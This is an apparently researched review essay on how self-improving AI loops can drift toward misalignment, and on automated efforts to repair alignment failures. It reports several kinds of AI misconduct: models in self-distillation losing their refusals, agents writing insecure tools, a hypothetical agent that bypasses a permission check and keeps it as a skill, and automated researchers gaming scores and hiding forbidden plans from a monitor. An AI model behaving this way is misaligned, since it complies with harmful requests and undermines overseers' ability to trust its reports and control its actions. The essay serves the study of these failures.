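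Larger models were affected more. Among six Qwen3 models, the smallest became slightly safer, and the increase in harmful compliance grew steadily with size, reaching 64 percentage points in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Larger models respond more strongly to extra text placed before their input, so the teacher and student differ more. A laboratory can't assume that a method that is safe on a small model will be safe on a large one.

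The headline figures may not be typical of self-training. The researchers reported each model at the point in training where it scored worst for safety on a set of validation questions, after excluding versions that produced too much nonsense. With longer training, the models eventually broke down. The training also wasn't meant to improve any skill, and no developer would want to train on refusals followed by "Excellent". It is still unclear whether the same thing happens when a model distils useful hints about programming.

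A model can comply with harmful requests without having harmful goals. These models complied with more than a quarter of the benchmark's requests at the start, so their safety training wasn't very strong. But their scores for school mathematics and following instructions didn't fall, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed that the models had almost completely stopped refusing harmful requests.

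### Values that persist on paper

Values looked much more stable in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, where six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. In each round it drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either saved it or declared itself finished. In some runs the model had no goal, and in others it was asked to make itself happier or better. Most runs were limited to 20 rounds, but one GPT-4o run lasted 101.

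Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in more than half of every model's runs. They were present from the first saved version and persisted even in the longest run. No model adopted deception, manipulation or power as a value, including in the runs without a goal.

In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt at some point lost all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Sometimes the model was only shortening the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but Claude may have stayed just as helpful, since it had learned to be helpful long before it wrote the prompt.

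Stable wording in the prompts is also weak evidence of stable behaviour. The study re-examined 20 of GPT-4o's changes from the long run by generating answers with the old and new prompts, then asking GPT-4o which were better without revealing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of the 20 cases, although it had described the changes as major advances when it made them. GPT-5.1 preferred the answers from its older prompts in eight cases and from its newer ones in three. Nobody ran the prompts through a standard safety test, so the models could have become more or less safe while their prompts still contained praise for honesty.

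This result is compatible with progressive misalignment, partly because a model could describe itself as honest and careful in every version of its prompt and still comply with more and more harmful requests.

The two loops also change different parts of the system. When a model rewrites its prompt, the same network writes every version. When five of the models were asked about their values directly, with no rewriting, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. Prompt rewriting resembles the control experiment in which the original teacher stayed in place and compliance didn't rise. In recursive self-distillation, the network changes and then teaches the next version, so there is no fixed teacher to keep later versions close to the original.

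A fixed network isn't a complete safeguard, though. In a run that aimed at happiness, GPT-4o's early prompts included a disclaimer that, as an AI, it didn't have emotions in the human sense. By the tenth version, the prompts no longer mentioned being an AI, and the later ones read like a wellness guide for people. An evaluator who only counted value words would have missed this change.

### Measuring drift

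In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to build a system that detects this kind of change. Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles, with feedback after each one. The tasks covered programming, school mathematics and factual questions that invite common misconceptions. After every cycle, the system compared the latest answer with the first and combined differences in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical pattern into a drift score. The process would stop if the score rose above 0.44 or if the answer completely failed to meet the task's rules.

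Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Quality rose by 18% in programming and 17% in mathematics, but by only 4% on the factual questions, which fits the earlier evidence that models improve most easily where they can check their work. All 170 rule violations came from the factual questions, and more than half were fabrications. This suggests that models could become less honest in a loop that rewards answers for sounding better.

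However, this is weak evidence about values. The model revised its answers without any retraining, so a bad habit from one task couldn't carry over to the next. The drift score measures how much the text has changed, so replacing a wrong answer with a right one counts as drift, while introducing a single false date might barely raise the score. The experiment also had no comparison run with the alarm switched off, so it can't show that the alarm prevented anything.

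Some of the figures are also hard to believe. Sahoo and colleagues report that 173 of 189 tasks settled down, but they give that share as 27.5% in one place and 91.5%, the correct figure, in another. They also report 117 relapses in a single task, although no task was supposed to run for more than 20 cycles.

### Other routes for inheritance

A system can pass on a change without retraining or rewriting its instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that keep improving as they work, and found that they could become less safe as they accumulated memories and could introduce security flaws into tools they made and reused. This happened even with agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models at the time. Agents with memory keep a growing record of what has worked before, which the prompt-rewriting experiment lacked, so their behaviour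 can drift even if the network stays the same.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two coding agents both find a way around a permission check. One finishes its task and keeps no record of the workaround. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well with it, and uses it again in later work. If a new model then trains on records of that work, it may learn the same workaround. Deleting the saved skill at that point wouldn't remove the workaround from the new model.

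They describe this as variation, selection and inheritance. The agent tries different methods, its scores favour some of them, and memories or training data preserve the favoured methods for later use. A scoring system that rewards finished tasks and ignores permission violations would select for the trick every time. Including security checks in the score could stop the second agent from saving the trick.

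Gong and colleagues also set a sensible standard of evidence. Several related systems that fail in the same way may have inherited the fault from a common ancestor or been exposed to the same bad data. Telling these apart requires records of what each system learned from and separate tests of its descendants. By that standard, a single unsafe answer from a self-improving agent isn't evidence of drift, and neither is one training run that makes a model less safe.

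A model can pass a trait to another model through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe work by Alex Cloud and colleagues on this effect, called "subliminal learning". For example, a model that likes owls generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to like owls too. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues later found that choosing particular subsets of an existing dataset can produce such effects, even though the chosen examples look unrelated to the trait.

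This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent drift by filtering. In the breeders' equation, a filter that can't detect a trait has zero correlation with it, so it won't change the trait however strict it is. A company could remove every mention of owls from the training data and still pass on the teacher's liking for them. Subliminal learning requires a teacher that already has the trait, so a developer could look for it there. But in progressive misalignment, the first teacher was safe, and the problem emerged only as the loop went on.

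### Automated repair

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten problems in small open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The problems included deception, flattery, power seeking, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

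For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and submit it for testing. It could then see its score and what the other agents had tried.

The scoring made it hard for a method to score well by improving on one test at the expense of the others. Each problem had three to five tests, and the score on each was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the new method covered. The agents had to raise the overall score, which was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that covers 60% of the distance on all three tests scores 60%, while one that covers 90%, 90% and 10% scores only 43%, although its ordinary average is higher. If a method brings no improvement on one of the tests, its overall score is zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged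 the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced the targeted behaviour in nearly all of the audits in which another AI tried to provoke it over longer conversations with the model. When agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

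The rules banned training data written by the agents or by any stronger model, and about three-quarters of the methods used answers generated by the model under repair. For flattery, 98% of the methods had the model produce answers that didn't flatter and then trained it on them, a form of self-distillation. Closely related techniques can therefore repair a model or damage it. The automated researchers had a specific fault to correct and measured it after every attempt, whereas in the progressive misalignment experiments the extra phrase didn't target any particular behavior and nothing in the loop intervened when refusals began to disappear.

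Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven problems. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison was unequal because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a laboratory could afford many attempts.

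In the test most relevant to takeoff, a weaker model had to repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That version had some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet could write new training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to improve all ten behaviours together, because fixing one can make another worse.

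In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for the idea that each generation could help correct the next, but it shows only one step of that process, and the score covers only the ten behaviours that Sonnet was trying to improve. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on them.

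The agents also cheated sometimes. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, the training data imitated the format of the tests, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one group. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the monitor was also based on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

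They see two larger difficulties. Agents can't improve a score that doesn't exist, so new or rare failures would go unfixed until somebody wrote a test for them. Some failures may also appear only when a system works by itself for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas if each takes half an hour to test, but far fewer if each takes a week. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is often easier to measure.

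### How close these loops are to frontier development

Gong and colleagues compare self-improving systems by how long their changes last, how much of themselves they can change, and how much of the loop runs without people. The most worrying result here, progressive misalignment, comes from a loop that changed the whole network, kept every change, and ran by itself once the researchers had set it up. Frontier development also makes lasting changes to whole networks, but people still decide much of what goes into training and which version to keep.

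They don't have to check every example for this to help. In the experiment with the gambling models, changing the judge was enough to reverse the drift. A developer who tested refusals between rounds would have noticed Phi-4's loss of safety long before compliance reached 94%, and could have gone back to an earlier version. A frontier model also trains on far more varied data than 20 requests, though the harmless questions in the table suggest that variety may not be enough.

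These techniques are also used outside small experiments. Meta used a form of distillation in the safety training of its Llama 2 models, and other researchers have proposed aligning models through self-distillation from conversations with users. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested something close to that proposal with simulated users, and it made the model less safe.

People's contribution is also changing. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. People supplied the list of problems, the tests and the rules, and the repairs depended on those. If AI systems took over that work too, the tests would become part of the loop, and a mistake in them could shape the models that write the next tests.

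Earlier models would have done this badly. In their notes on improving their own prompts, none of the six models considered that the result of a single test conversation might be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8's most common way of cheating was to run the same model again in the hope of a better score, so it clearly understood that test scores are noisy.
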